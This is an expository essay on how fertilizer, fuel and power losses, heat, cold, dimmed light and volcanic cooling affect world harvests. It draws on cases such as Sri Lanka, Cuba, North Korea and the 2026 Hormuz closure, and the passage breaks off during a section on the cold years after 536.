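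The trade network also depends on a few political decisions. Trade weakened slowly when Jehn and colleagues removed countries at random, but when they removed the most active exporters first, it collapsed after 10 to 20% were gone. After a sunlight reduction, the world wheat trade would effectively end if Australia stopped exporting. India restricted rice exports in 2007 despite record harvests, so importers could hardly count on Australia to keep exporting during a global famine.

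## What happens to harvests when fertilizer, fuel and power are lost

Grain stocks can help feed people until the next harvest, but most farmers need fertilizer, diesel and electricity to grow it. An event that stopped those supplies could severely cut food production without changing the climate or reducing the amount of farmland.

### Nitrogen from air and gas

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but a strong bond holds its atoms together in pairs, and plants cannot break it. Until the twentieth century, farmers relied on manure, mined deposits, and crops such as beans and clover, whose root bacteria can break the bond. Since 1913, factories have also done it with the Haber-Bosch process, usually using natural gas:

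CH₄ + 2H₂O → CO₂ + 4H₂

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

In the first reaction, steam and methane produce hydrogen. In the second, the hydrogen reacts with nitrogen from the air to form ammonia over an iron catalyst, at 400 to 500°C and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Many factories then combine the ammonia with the leftover carbon dioxide to make urea, a solid fertilizer that is 46% nitrogen and easy to ship.

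Ammonia plants use natural gas as both their raw material and their main source of heat, so they have to stop when they lose it. Ammonia production takes only about 2% of the world's energy. Expanding industries could therefore greatly harm farming just by outbidding fertilizer makers for gas.

Two studies used different methods to estimate how many people this nitrogen feeds. In *Enriching the Earth* (2001), Vaclav Smil calculated that fertilizer supplied about half the nitrogen that reached the world's fields in the mid-1990s. Because people also got some protein from pasture and fish, he concluded that about 40% of humanity depended on fertilizer nitrogen. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) based its estimate on yields. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. The paper attributed most of the increase to fertilizer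 nitrogen and estimated that it fed 48% of people.

Losing fertilizer could kill fewer than 40 to 48% of people, because both estimates assume current diets and farming methods. In a shortage, people could eat the grain that now goes to animals, and farmers could plant more beans and return more waste to the soil. Humanity excretes more than 30 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, about 4 kg per person, compared with about 119 million tonnes in fertilizer. But collecting human waste from cities would take years, and much of the nitrogen would escape into the air or water on the way.

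Without fertilizer, yields would fall, but not to zero. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have grown wheat on one strip of the Broadbalk field without fertilizer or manure since 1843. That strip still yields about a tonne per hectare, though fertilized strips yield several times as much.

### Sri Lanka, Cuba and North Korea

Three countries have lost much of their fertilizer within a short time, and two of them lost much of their fuel as well.

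| Country | What farmers lost | Yields before and after | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, for about seven months from May 2021 | Rice: about 4.5 tonnes per hectare in 2021, about 3 in 2022 | No famine |
| Cuba | About three-quarters of fertilizer imports and half of fuel after 1989 | Sugar cane: nearly 60 tonnes per hectare in 1990, about 35 by 1994 | No mass starvation |
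| North Korea | Most fertilizer and much fuel and electricity during the 1990s | Rice: roughly half the official late-1980s yield by 1997 | About 240,000 to 1 million |

Sri Lanka's ban on fertilizer imports comes closest to a test of losing fertilizer alone. The government imposed it to move the country to organic farming, though it was also short of foreign currency. It lifted the ban in November 2021, but farmers had already planted the main rice crop, and many could not get or afford fertilizer in time. The rice harvest fell by 34%, from about 5.2 million tonnes in 2021 to 3.4 million in 2022. Fuel shortages probably contributed to the loss in the second half of 2022.

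In September 2022 the UN found that 6.3 million Sri Lankans, more than a quarter of the population, were acutely short of food. The country avoided famine because it imported rice, India lent it money for food and fuel, and international lenders paid for new fertilizer.

Cuba's crisis lasted for years. The Soviet Union had bought Cuban sugar at high prices and supplied most of the island's oil, fertilizer and imported grain. After that trade collapsed, average food energy fell from about 2,900 kcal a day to 1,863 in 1993 (Franco and colleagues, 2007), slightly below the survival ration of 1,911 kcal. Adults lost several kilograms on average, and more than 50,000 people developed a disease of the eyes and nerves that doctors linked to poor diet.

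Yet very few Cubans starved. The government kept rationing food, so the shortage did not fall entirely on the poorest. It also allowed people to hold dollars in 1993 and reopened farmers' markets in 1994. Tourism brought in money to buy food abroad, and farmers and city gardeners could grow something all year.

North Korea had less farmland and a much shorter growing season. Its farms relied on heavy fertilizer use and electric irrigation pumps, and its railways were mostly electric. When cheap Soviet fuel and spare parts stopped arriving, fertilizer plants, pumps and trains failed together. Floods in 1995 and 1996 destroyed crops and filled coal mines with water, worsening the power shortage. UN missions estimated the grain harvest at about 4.1 million tonnes in 1995 and 2.7 million in 1997.

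Government policy then made the famine deadlier. Most city dwellers depended on state rations, and the government cut deliveries to the industrial northeast while restricting travel and private trade. It did not appeal widely for foreign aid until 1995. Haggard and Noland (2007) argue in *Famine in North Korea* that the government also cut its commercial food imports as aid arrived, which offset much of the aid's benefit.

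Goodkind and West (2001) estimated 600,000 to 1 million excess deaths in North Korea, and Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) estimated 240,000 to 420,000. Together, these estimates span roughly 1 to 5% of a population of about 22 million. Yields fell by a third or more in all three countries, so the size of the loss cannot explain why hundreds of thousands died in North Korea and almost nobody died in the other two. The amount of food each government could import and the way it distributed food mattered more.

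### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, disrupted fertilizer supplies worldwide by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Up to 30% of the world's fertilizer trade had passed through the strait, according to an International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) estimate in bne IntelliNews' *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security* (2026).

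Fertilizer production fell along with shipping. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reports that Iran halted ammonia production, and that Qatar suspended production of urea, ammonia and sulfur after damage to key facilities. India made less fertilizer because it received less liquefied natural gas. By April, urea cost more than $850 a tonne, 80% more than in February and the highest price in four years.

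Phosphate prices rose less at first, by 22% between the start of the war and 17 April, compared with 53% for nitrogen (Leconte-Demarsy, *Landscape of fertilizer markets*, 2026). But phosphate makers need sulfur, which oil and gas companies remove from their fuel, to make the sulfuric acid that dissolves phosphate rock. Plants can hardly use the rock in its natural form. S&P Global estimates that nearly half of the world's sulfur trade is exposed to disruption at Hormuz (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks*, 2026). The World Bank found that sulfur prices had doubled since January.

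The Strait of Hormuz reopened in June after more than 100 days of disruption (Arab News, *Strait of Hormuz reopens but UN warns poorest nations will face lasting*, 2026). By 8 July the ceasefire was close to collapse (Council on Foreign Relations, *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*). In late August the strait was closed again, and Iran would not reopen it unless the United States accepted Iranian conditions (Ehab and Choukeir, *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say*, 2026). At the end of October, Rahman reported that Middle East fertilizer exports had fallen by 70% (*Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, 2026).

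Nitrogen nevertheless became cheaper. In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) described nitrogen markets as returning to pre-war levels. China then allowed two more rounds of urea exports, which traders estimated at 1.5 to 2 million tonnes each. In India's next tender, sellers offered urea for as little as $352 a tonne, according to the *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) from IFDC, a fertilizer and soil organisation. But India secured only 410,000 of the 1.7 million tonnes it wanted, because most suppliers refused to sell at such low prices.

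By 22 November, urea at Baltic ports cost 12% less than in October, according to Kommersant's *Цены на карбамид в портах Балтики с октября снизились на 12%* (2026). The newspaper attributed the fall to high stocks in some countries and weak demand in Europe, the United States and Southeast Asia. If prices are low because farmers are buying less fertilizer, yields may fall at the next harvest even though fertilizer is cheaper.

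Phosphate did not recover as well. IFDC reported in October that producers still couldn't get enough affordable sulfur and were keeping their production cuts. Brazilian farmers had switched to another phosphate fertilizer and imported a record 1.7 million tonnes of it between January and September.

Despite all this, in December FAO forecast a 2026 grain harvest only 1.7% below the previous year's. In November, it expected wheat and maize harvests above their five-year averages, but it expected less rice because of bad weather and lower profits for growers.

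The effect was small partly because, as the World Bank notes, farmers in the Northern Hemisphere had already secured much of their fertilizer before prices jumped. Exporters also moved some Gulf fertilizer overland, and natural gas prices rose less than they had after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The loss was also small compared with total fertilizer use. The Middle East normally supplies nearly a quarter of the roughly 55 million tonnes of urea traded each year. If those exports fell by 70% for a full year, the world would lose about 9 million tonnes of urea, containing about 4 million tonnes of nitrogen, or 3 to 4% of the nitrogen in all the fertilizer farmers use. Lost ammonia exports and lower output elsewhere would raise the total, but it would still be far from a worldwide loss of fertilizer.

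The 2027 harvest is at greater risk, because farmers have been buying fertilizer for it since prices rose. FAO found that fertilizer was least affordable relative to crop prices between April and June, and expects the world to produce less nitrogen fertilizer in 2026. Food Security Portal's *The Iran war* warns that farmers in Brazil and Argentina may use less fertilizer or plant crops that need less. Late deliveries can do as much harm as high prices, because crops need nitrogen at particular stages of growth.

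The Food Security Portal points out that subsidies in India and Pakistan shield farmers from world prices, so their demand falls less when supplies are short. Farmers without subsidies then have to cut back more. *The Iran war’s impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* (Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues, 2026) identifies countries in Africa and South Asia that depend on Gulf fertilizer and gas as the most vulnerable.

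A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, could add to the losses. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) warns that drought, heat or floods could worsen the effect of using less fertilizer. It also notes that grain stocks and other suppliers provide a buffer, so a global food shortage is not inevitable.

### A model of worldwide infrastructure loss

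*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen if electricity and industry failed everywhere. It lists solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic as possible causes. The large transformers that such events could destroy take 12 to 24 months to replace, even when factories are working.

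They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected wheat, maize, rice and soya bean yields from around 2010, together with data on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then fitted a separate statistical model for each crop:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here μ is the expected yield, each *x* is an input or a local condition, and each β measures its effect. Because the equation uses the logarithm of yield, the effects multiply. If losing one input cuts the yield by 40% and losing another cuts it by 30%, losing both leaves 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the original yield.

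The researchers fitted each model to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. The fit was best for maize and worst for soya beans. Finally, they changed the inputs to match a world without industry and calculated the new yields.

In the first year, farmers lose all irrigation that needs powered pumps. They still have diesel for their machines and use leftover stocks of fertilizer, equal to about 12% of a normal year's nitrogen. From the second year, they have no synthetic fertilizer, pesticides or fuel. Working cattle pull the ploughs and provide the only manure.

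| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |

Soya beans do well at first because bacteria in their roots supply nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall when machinery stops. Maize depends most on irrigation, and cutting irrigation alone from the highest level in the data to the lowest reduces yields by 40%. Wheat depends most on nitrogen, and the same cut in nitrogen reduces yields by 45%.

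Yields fall most in regions that use the most industrial inputs. North America and Oceania lose about 30% of their yields in the first year and 48% later, while Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. In parts of Central Europe, the loss reaches 75%. Africa's losses average about 26% over both periods, because many of its farmers use little fertilizer or machinery.

Weighted by current harvests, the combined yield of the three grains falls by about a third in the first year and by 45% later. The world could absorb a 44% loss if people ate all the remaining grain at the survival ration. The yields in this model would therefore feed nearly everyone if governments could share the food perfectly, but there would be an enormous famine if animals kept eating grain or deliveries broke down.

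Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would be larger than their estimates, because they had no suitable data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed from specialised companies, and seed saved from those plants gives a poorer crop. Varieties bred for plentiful fertilizer may also fail more often without it. An earlier literature review put the drop in yields at 60%, which would return them to pre-industrial levels. The remaining 40% of today's grain could still feed about 70% of humanity at the survival ration.

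The models also tend to overestimate harvests in fields where yields are already low. For rice, they imply that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which the researchers suspect comes from poor or mismatched data.

A deeper problem with comparing places to predict the effects of a sudden loss is that farmers in low-input regions already have suitable seed, tools, animals and experience. A farmer in Iowa who lost diesel and fertilizer would have none of these ready. The researchers assume one working animal for every five hectares, which would require about 300 million cattle for the world's cropland. The world has nearly five times that many, but few have ever pulled a plough.

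The assumption about fuel also looks optimistic. World diesel stocks would cover about 16 months of farming if, as the researchers assume, farms got all of them and essential transport used petrol. But most heavy lorries run on diesel, as do the emergency generators at hospitals and waterworks, so farms might run out during the first year.

### Water and food in a power cut

Waterworks use electricity to pump water from rivers and wells, push it through filters and deliver it under pressure. They also need chemicals to make dirt settle and to kill germs. Chlorine, the most common disinfectant, is made by passing an electric current through salt water, so a long power failure would stop its production. Tanks on hills and towers can supply water by gravity, but they usually hold about a day's supply or less. When pressure drops, dirty water can leak into the pipes, and sewage pumps may fail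 at the same time.

Almost all of Venezuela lost power on 7 March 2019, and much of the country stayed dark for about five days. Caracas lies about 900 metres above sea level and gets most of its water from reservoirs far below, so its taps ran dry when the pumps stopped. Within days, people were filling containers from mountain streams and from a drain that empties into the polluted Guaire river. Dozens of deaths were reported, mostly in hospitals. Engineers restored most of the power within about a week, before lack of water could kill large numbers of people.

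Going without clean water for longer can kill many people when they are crowded together, as it did among Rwandan refugees in 1994. That July, between 500,000 and 800,000 of them fled to the area around Goma, in what was then Zaire, and many drank untreated lake water. The Goma Epidemiology Group (1995) found that nearly 50,000 died in the first month, mostly of cholera and dysentery. Between 20 and 35 people per 10,000 died each day, a rate that would halve a population in about seven to twelve months if it continued. The death rate fell sharply in the second month, after relief workers had brought in clean water and treated the sick.

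City dwellers might avoid such an epidemic by boiling water, if they had fuel. Many would also leave, but they would need food and clean water wherever they went.

Losing electricity would also disrupt the food supply at every stage from farm to kitchen. In *What happens during a blackout* (2011), the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag studied a hypothetical two-week outage across several German states. On farms, ventilation and milking machines fail, and animals in large closed barns can die within hours. Refrigerated food spoils. Lorries have trouble refuelling because filling station pumps need electricity. The office considered shops the most vulnerable part of the food supply and expected them to run out of food within days. It concluded that the authorities could not reliably supply people with essential goods after the first few days, even with help from the rest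 of Germany.

Losing water would affect farms more slowly than cities, but over a much larger area. Irrigated land makes up about 20% of the world's cultivated area and produces 40% of its food, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. Gravity-fed canals would keep working for a while. Farmers who pump groundwater would lose their supply as soon as the power or diesel ran out, and a few dry weeks at the wrong time can ruin a crop.

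### Comparing the cases with the model

Sri Lanka's rice harvest offers a rough check on the model. It fell by 34% when farmers lost most of their fertilizer and pesticides but kept much of their fuel and irrigation. In the model, rice yields fall by about the same amount, 35%, but after farmers lose nearly all industrial inputs. This suggests that a sudden loss of inputs does more damage than a comparison between high-input and low-input regions implies. It supports the researchers' own view that their estimates of the damage are too low. But one year in one country is weak evidence about the world, particularly because Sri Lanka was also in a financial crisis.

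The cases also include rationing, black markets and bad government decisions, which a model of yields leaves out. But all three countries had outside help: Sri Lanka borrowed money, Cuba attracted tourists and North Korea eventually received food aid. After a worldwide infrastructure loss, every country would be short of fuel and fertilizer at the same time.

The model covers a worldwide loss, but no country has ever experienced anything like the conditions it simulates for the second year. It also estimates only harvests, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that transport still works well enough to deliver farm supplies and distribute food. If transport failed, a city could starve even with grain a few hundred kilometres away. In a long blackout, many of its people might die of waterborne disease before they starved.

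## What experiments and field statistics show about crops, temperature and light

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled farms that had lost their fuel and fertilizer but kept their usual weather. Farms with plenty of fuel and fertilizer can also lose their harvests to heat, cold or dim light. Agronomists know these dangers much better, because they can warm, chill or shade one plot, leave the next one alone, and weigh the grain from both.

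### How heat damages a crop

Leaves tolerate heat much better than flowers do. According to *The incredible vulnerability that reproduction poses for plant species*, some plants survive brief exposure to nearly 60°C, but the pollen, egg cells and seeds of crops and garden plants develop best at about 26°C. A field can therefore stay green through a hot spell and still produce little grain.

Heat damages crops most when they are flowering. Three to five days at 35 to 38°C make 50 to 80% of a rice plant's spikelets sterile, according to *Molecular insights and translational opportunities to enhance heat tolerance in rice*. Each spikelet is a small flower that would otherwise produce one grain.

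Long (2025), in *Needs and opportunities to future-proof crops and the use of crop systems*, reviewed the thresholds for the four main crops.

| Crop | Best temperature while grain forms | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 15°C | Yield falls by about 6% per degree |
| Soya beans | 23°C | Seeds grow more slowly and stay smaller, with no yield at 39°C |
| Rice | 25°C | Yield falls by about 10% per degree, to nothing at 35°C |
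| Maize | Below 30°C | Kernels grow more slowly from 30°C, and pollen begins to fail at 35°C |

Warmth reduces wheat yield mainly by speeding up the plant's development, which gives its leaves fewer days of sunlight in which to fill the grain. *Effects of Temperature, Precipitation, and Sunshine on Cold-Tolerant Wheat Yield* found that, in a 20-year record from northern Japan, extra sunshine while the grain was filling offset some of the loss.

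Hot air also dries plants out. At 50% relative humidity, air at 35°C draws water from a leaf about 1.8 times as strongly as air at 25°C. The plant saves water by closing the pores in its leaves, but this also shuts out the carbon dioxide it needs to grow. The pores can close even when the soil is moist, according to *Concurrent improvements in maize yield and drought resistance through breeding advances*. Long points out that very few heating experiments controlled the dryness of the air, so most cannot separate the effect of heat from that of dry air.

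### Frost, cold flowers and unripe grain

Maize comes from the tropics and has little resistance to cold. *Recent Advances in the Analysis of Cold Tolerance in Maize* reports that its seedlings grow slowly below 10°C and stop growing at 6 to 8°C. Several hours at about −2°C are lethal, according to Nielsen (2022) in *Hybrid Maturity Decisions for Delayed Planting*.

Even mildly cool weather can reduce rice yields if it comes while the plants are flowering or ripening, because it leaves husks empty. *Design of Temperature Insurance Index and Risk Zonation for Single-Season Rice* reports that the China Meteorological Administration classes the damage at these stages as slight after three or four days averaging below 20°C, and as severe after more than seven.

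Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analysis and dose–response analysis of low-temperature stress effects on rice yield*, combined 1,453 measurements from experiments on chilled rice. Cold reduced the yield per plant by 18% when it came just before the flower heads emerged, by 16% around flowering, and by 6% while the grain was filling. The yield results come mostly from cold spells of ten days or less, and longer spells did more damage, so a whole cold summer would probably reduce yields by much more than 18%.

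A crop can also fail without any frost or cold spell, simply because the season is too cool for it to ripen. Agronomists measure the warmth a crop receives in degree-days. For maize, *Projected climate and agronomic implications for corn production* gives the formula

degree-days in one day = (T_max + T_min)/2 − 10°C

where T_max counts as 30°C on hotter days and T_min as 10°C on colder nights.

Suppose a crop needs 1,500 degree-days above 10°C. A 150-day season averaging 20°C provides them, at ten per day. If the season is 3°C cooler, each day contributes seven and the total is only 1,050. At that rate the crop would need another 64 days. If planted on 1 May, it would ripen at the beginning of December instead of the end of September, and frost would kill it long before then. Yet 17°C is an ordinary temperature, about the July average in central England.

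These numbers are realistic for maize. Michigan State University's *Using growing degree days in making corn hybrid maturity selections* describes trials of five varieties that needed 1,240 to 1,510 degree-days (converted from Fahrenheit). Southern Michigan receives about 1,330 to 1,720 between May and September, so all five can ripen in its warmer parts. A cooling of 3°C would remove up to 460 degree-days, and only the warmest places would then have enough for the earliest variety. Michigan's Upper Peninsula, with 670 to 1,170, is already too cool for any of them.

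Farmers can adjust to some extent. In Nielsen's research, maize planted a month late needed about 110 fewer degree-days of warmth to ripen, and he advises some growers to switch to earlier-maturing varieties when spring planting slips to late May. Farmers in the cool parts of northeast China spread plastic film over the soil to warm it. But farmers have to choose their seed before they know how cold the summer will be. Early varieties also tend to yield less, because they spend less time growing.

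### Yields and weather in the field

Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, used ordinary changes in the weather as their experiment. They collected maize, soya and cotton yields from most American counties for 1950 to 2005, including about 106,000 county harvests of maize. For each growing season, they estimated how long the fields had spent at each degree of temperature. Their model was, in essence,

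ln(yield) = ∫ g(h) φ(h) dh + other factors

where φ(h) is the time spent at temperature *h* and g(h) is the effect of that time on the harvest. The other factors include rainfall, improving technology and fixed differences between counties, such as soil.

Yields rose gently with temperature up to 29°C for maize, 30°C for soya beans and 32°C for cotton, and fell steeply above those points. Replacing 24 hours at 29°C with 24 hours at 40°C reduced the year's maize yield by about 7%. Ten such replacements would halve it. Real days are hottest for only a few hours, so ten hot afternoons would do much less damage.

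Most of this effect does not show up in average temperatures, because a summer of hot afternoons and cool nights can have the same average as one with steady temperatures. Schlenker and Roberts compared their forecasts for 2070–2099 with those of a simpler model based on the seasonal average temperature.

| Warming scenario | Change in yields, using the seasonal average | Change in yields, using time at each temperature |
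|---|---|---|
| Slowest | −16% to +3% | −30% to −46% |
| Fastest | −30% to +6% | −63% to −82% |

The forecasts assume that farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places, and they exclude any benefit from extra carbon dioxide. Schlenker and Roberts looked for signs of past adaptation. Maize responded to heat in much the same way in southern states as in northern ones. The temperature above which heat did harm was about the same before and after 1978, although average yields had doubled, so the gains had apparently come without making maize much more tolerant of heat. Farmers might try harder to adapt if losses drove up prices.

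Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, extended the question to the rest of the world. They gathered data on yields of maize, soya beans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. Because they could not observe most of what farmers did to cope with heat, they assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation manage their crops in similar ways, and inferred the effect of adaptation from differences in yields.

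Each degree of global warming would reduce crop production by about 120 kcal per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Adaptation and rising incomes would offset 23% of the loss in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century, but only 6% and 12% under moderate emissions. Under very high emissions, American maize yields would fall by 45% by the end of the century. Schlenker and Roberts forecast a fall of 74 to 79% under fast warming. The two studies use different climate scenarios, so adaptation can explain only part of the gap.

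The rich grain-growing regions lost the most, up to 41% of their yields under very high emissions. Farmers there have little experience with heat, while many in hotter countries already adapt their planting and irrigation to it. The poorest regions lost 28%, largely because of damage to cassava.

Rice is the main exception. Climate Impact Lab's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt* estimates a 50% chance that global rice yields will rise, mostly because rice benefits from warmer nights. Long, however, expects a further 1.2°C of warming to cut rice yields by 16%, though his figure is for today's varieties. Hultgren and colleagues project that adaptation will prevent 79% of the damage to rice by 2100.

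The effect of warming on yields also depends on the season. In Italy, one extra degree throughout June and August reduced maize yields by 3.3 to 5.8%, according to *The impact of abnormal temperatures on crop yields in Italy* (2026). The closest earlier estimate, for one degree of warming across the whole year, was a loss of about 1%.

Hultgren and colleagues project that even 4°C of warming would cause a global crop loss equal to about 17% of food consumption per person. Many of the poor could go hungry, but the world could make up that shortfall by feeding less grain to animals. Gradual warming within the range of these studies would therefore not kill most people through lower yields alone.

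### Dim light and scattered light

Photosynthesis in a leaf increases with brightness, then levels off. In C3 plants such as wheat, rice and soya beans, it levels off in weaker light than in maize, a C4 plant that uses a different chemical pathway to capture carbon dioxide.

Scattered light can partly make up for dimmer light because direct sunlight falls mainly on the upper leaves, which often have more than they can use, while light from a hazy sky reaches the shaded leaves below. Suppose the top leaf of a plant receives 100 units of light and a lower leaf 10, and neither can use more than 50. Together they use 60. Haze that reduces the top leaf's light to 92 and raises the lower leaf's to 15 cuts the total from 110 to 107, but the plant now uses 65. A plant whose leaves could use all the light they received would lose about 3%.

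Shading trials measure how much yield crops lose when something blocks their light. *Contrasting yield responses at varying levels of shade* (Laub, Pataczek and colleagues, 2022) combined 58 studies of crops grown under cloth, nets or solar panels, or among taller plants. With 40% less light, maize produced 45% of its normal yield, and beans and other grain legumes produced 50%. Wheat and similar cereals tolerated mild shade better, losing a smaller percentage of their yield than of their light until the shade reached about 15%. Berries and fruit yielded 14% more with 20% less light.

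Individual trials vary widely around these averages. In *Improving maize grain yield by matching maize growth and solar radiation*, one Chinese maize variety lost 35% of its yield under 50% shade when planted thinly and 51% when planted densely. Under 15% shade it had no significant loss at any density. Four varieties of purple rice lost 17 to 44% of their yield under 30% shade, according to *Genotypic Variation of Purple Rice in Response to Shading*. Farmers facing years of dim light could therefore save part of the harvest by planting less densely and choosing tolerant varieties, if they had the seed.

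Shading trials on their own understate the harm that a disaster dimming the whole sky would do to crops already short of warmth. Such a disaster would also make the weather colder, while a cloth over a field leaves the regional climate unchanged. In hot, dry places, shade can even help plants by saving water.

Volcanoes provide a global test. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, which formed a haze of sulfate droplets high in the atmosphere. *Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions* (Proctor, Hsiang and colleagues, 2018) used records from 859 weather stations to measure the change in sunlight. Direct light fell by 21% and scattered light rose by 20%, so total light fell by only 2.5%.

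They then compared each country's yields in hazy and clear years, allowing for temperature, rain, clouds and El Niño. Through its effect on light, the haze reduced maize yields by 9.3% and yields of wheat, rice and soya beans by 4.8%. The maize figure comes from an estimated coefficient of −0.649 per unit of optical depth, a measure of how opaque the haze is. Pinatubo added 0.15 on average, which multiplies maize yields by e^(−0.649 × 0.15), or 0.907. Cooler weather probably offset some of this loss in actual harvests.

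A loss of 9.3% is surprisingly large for a 2.5% fall in light. That is almost 4% of yield for each 1% of light, while maize in the shading trials lost only about 1.4% per 1%, even though it had no extra scattered light to compensate. Proctor and colleagues accept that something else, such as more ultraviolet light, may explain part of the result.

*Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains* (2026) examined another possible reason. Using the same data, it reproduced the maize coefficient exactly. It then weighted each country by the area of maize it grows, whereas Proctor and colleagues had weighted all countries equally, so that one with a few thousand hectares counted as much as the United States. The paper concludes that the change in light modestly benefited plants. The evidence from Pinatubo therefore leaves in doubt whether the change in light helped or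 harmed crops, and the larger estimate for maize is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a deeper dimming.

The direction of soot's effect is easier to predict. Sulfate droplets mostly scatter light, while soot absorbs it, so crops under soot would benefit much less from scattered light. The shading trials are therefore a better guide to dimming by soot.

### Thin losses and lost regions

A 10% fall in the world harvest can mean that every field yields a tenth less, or that a tenth of the cropland produces nothing. In the first case, most farming families still have most of their food. In the second, people across whole regions depend on grain from elsewhere and starve if exporters keep it.

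Cooling tends to cause regional failures, because crops near the cold edge of their range have little warmth to spare. A cool summer could make maize fail in southern Michigan but leave it unharmed, or even improve it, in a hotter country. In Proctor and colleagues' simulation of deliberate cooling with sulfate haze, temperatures over farmland fell by 0.88°C and the cooling alone raised maize yields by 6.3%. Modest cooling might therefore not reduce the world's average yield even if northern farmers lost their crop. Several of the largest grain exporters are in the north, so importers would lose supplies too.

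As the climate warms, farmers in the hottest regions run out of crops to switch to. With 1.5 to 2°C of global warming, some cropland near the equator would have a climate in which nobody currently grows any of 30 major food crops, according to *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes*. The affected share of farmland increases considerably above 2°C. If cooling kept maize from ripening in Michigan, farmers there could at least try crops from colder places, but equatorial farmers facing warming have no hotter place to take crops from.

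### Why ten degrees is not ten times one degree

The 4.4% loss per degree is a share of recommended food consumption, while the 44% loss that the world could survive with strict rationing is a share of the grain harvest. Multiplying the first figure by ten gives the second, but the match means very little because they measure different things and nobody has observed farming in a world 10°C warmer.

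Heat damage to crops is nonlinear. Warming a 32°C afternoon by 3°C begins to damage maize pollen, while warming it by 10°C takes it past the 35 to 39°C at which Long reports large or complete losses for crops that are flowering or forming grain. Land warms more than the ocean, so average global warming of 10°C would mean more than 10°C in most fields.

Cold has a different pattern, with crops failing first in cooler regions and then closer to the equator as the cooling increases. In the degree-day example, 3°C of cooling is enough to ruin the crop, so another 7°C can't add to the loss in that field. A loss per degree estimated from one region would therefore be wrong for the world, and a world average from mild years would miss the failures that greater cooling would cause.

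Yield statistics can also miss total crop failures. Schlenker and Roberts's yields are each county's production divided by the area harvested, so an abandoned field is counted in neither figure. This omission matters little in ordinary years, when farmers harvest nearly everything, but it would hide much of the damage in a catastrophic year.

Adaptation is just as hard to extrapolate. Hultgren and colleagues could estimate how Iowa's farmers might cope with a hotter climate because farmers elsewhere already live in one. At 10°C of warming, many regions would have climates in which no one farms today. But farmers could plant crops in parts of Canada and Siberia that are now too cold, if the soil were good enough and people had years to clear fields and build roads. They would not have that time if crops were lost within a year or two.

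## What past climate shocks did to harvests, people and species

The sulfate haze from a large volcanic eruption can cool whole continents within a year, too fast for farmers to move their crops. Three episodes left enough evidence to compare the cooling with what happened to people.

| Eruptions | Cooling | Effect on food | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified volcanoes, about 536 and 540 | European summers 1.6–2.5°C colder in 536 and 1.4–2.7°C colder in 541 | Widespread reports of famine, no harvest totals | No reliable total, and plague struck from 541 |
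| Laki, Iceland, 1783–84 | About 1.3°C in Europe and North America for two or three years | Iceland lost half its cattle and nearly four-fifths of its sheep | About 8,000 Icelanders, a sixth of the population |
| Tambora, Indonesia, 1815 | 0.4–0.8°C over the year in the tropics and the rest of the Northern Hemisphere | Maize failed in New England, grain and potatoes in much of western Europe | More than 60,000 near the volcano, tens of thousands elsewhere |

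### The cold years after 536

Networks of weather stations date only from the 1780s, so the evidence for earlier cooling comes mainly from polar ice and tree rings. Snow in Greenland and Antarctica buries volcanic sulfate in yearly layers. Researchers drill ice cores, melt them slowly and measure the sulfur in each layer. If a peak appears at both poles in the same year, the volcano was probably in the tropics, because haze from tropical eruptions spreads toward both poles.

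Trees near the cold limit of their range grow narrower, less dense rings in cold summers. Frost during the growing season can also deform the wood. PAGES Magazine (2015) describes a Siberian pine from Mongolia with narrow, distorted rings for the years 536 and 537.

In first-millennium records, tree rings used to seem to respond seven years late to eruptions recorded in ice cores. Sigl, Winstrup and colleagues (2015), in *Timing and climate forcing of volcanic eruptions for the past 2,500 years*, traced the delay to a dating error in the ice cores. An event in 775, probably a burst of particles from space, had left extra carbon-14 in tree rings around the world and extra beryllium-10 in the ice, but the existing ice chronologies dated it to 768. With the dates corrected, 15 of the 16 coldest summers between 500 BCE and 1000 CE followed large eruptions.

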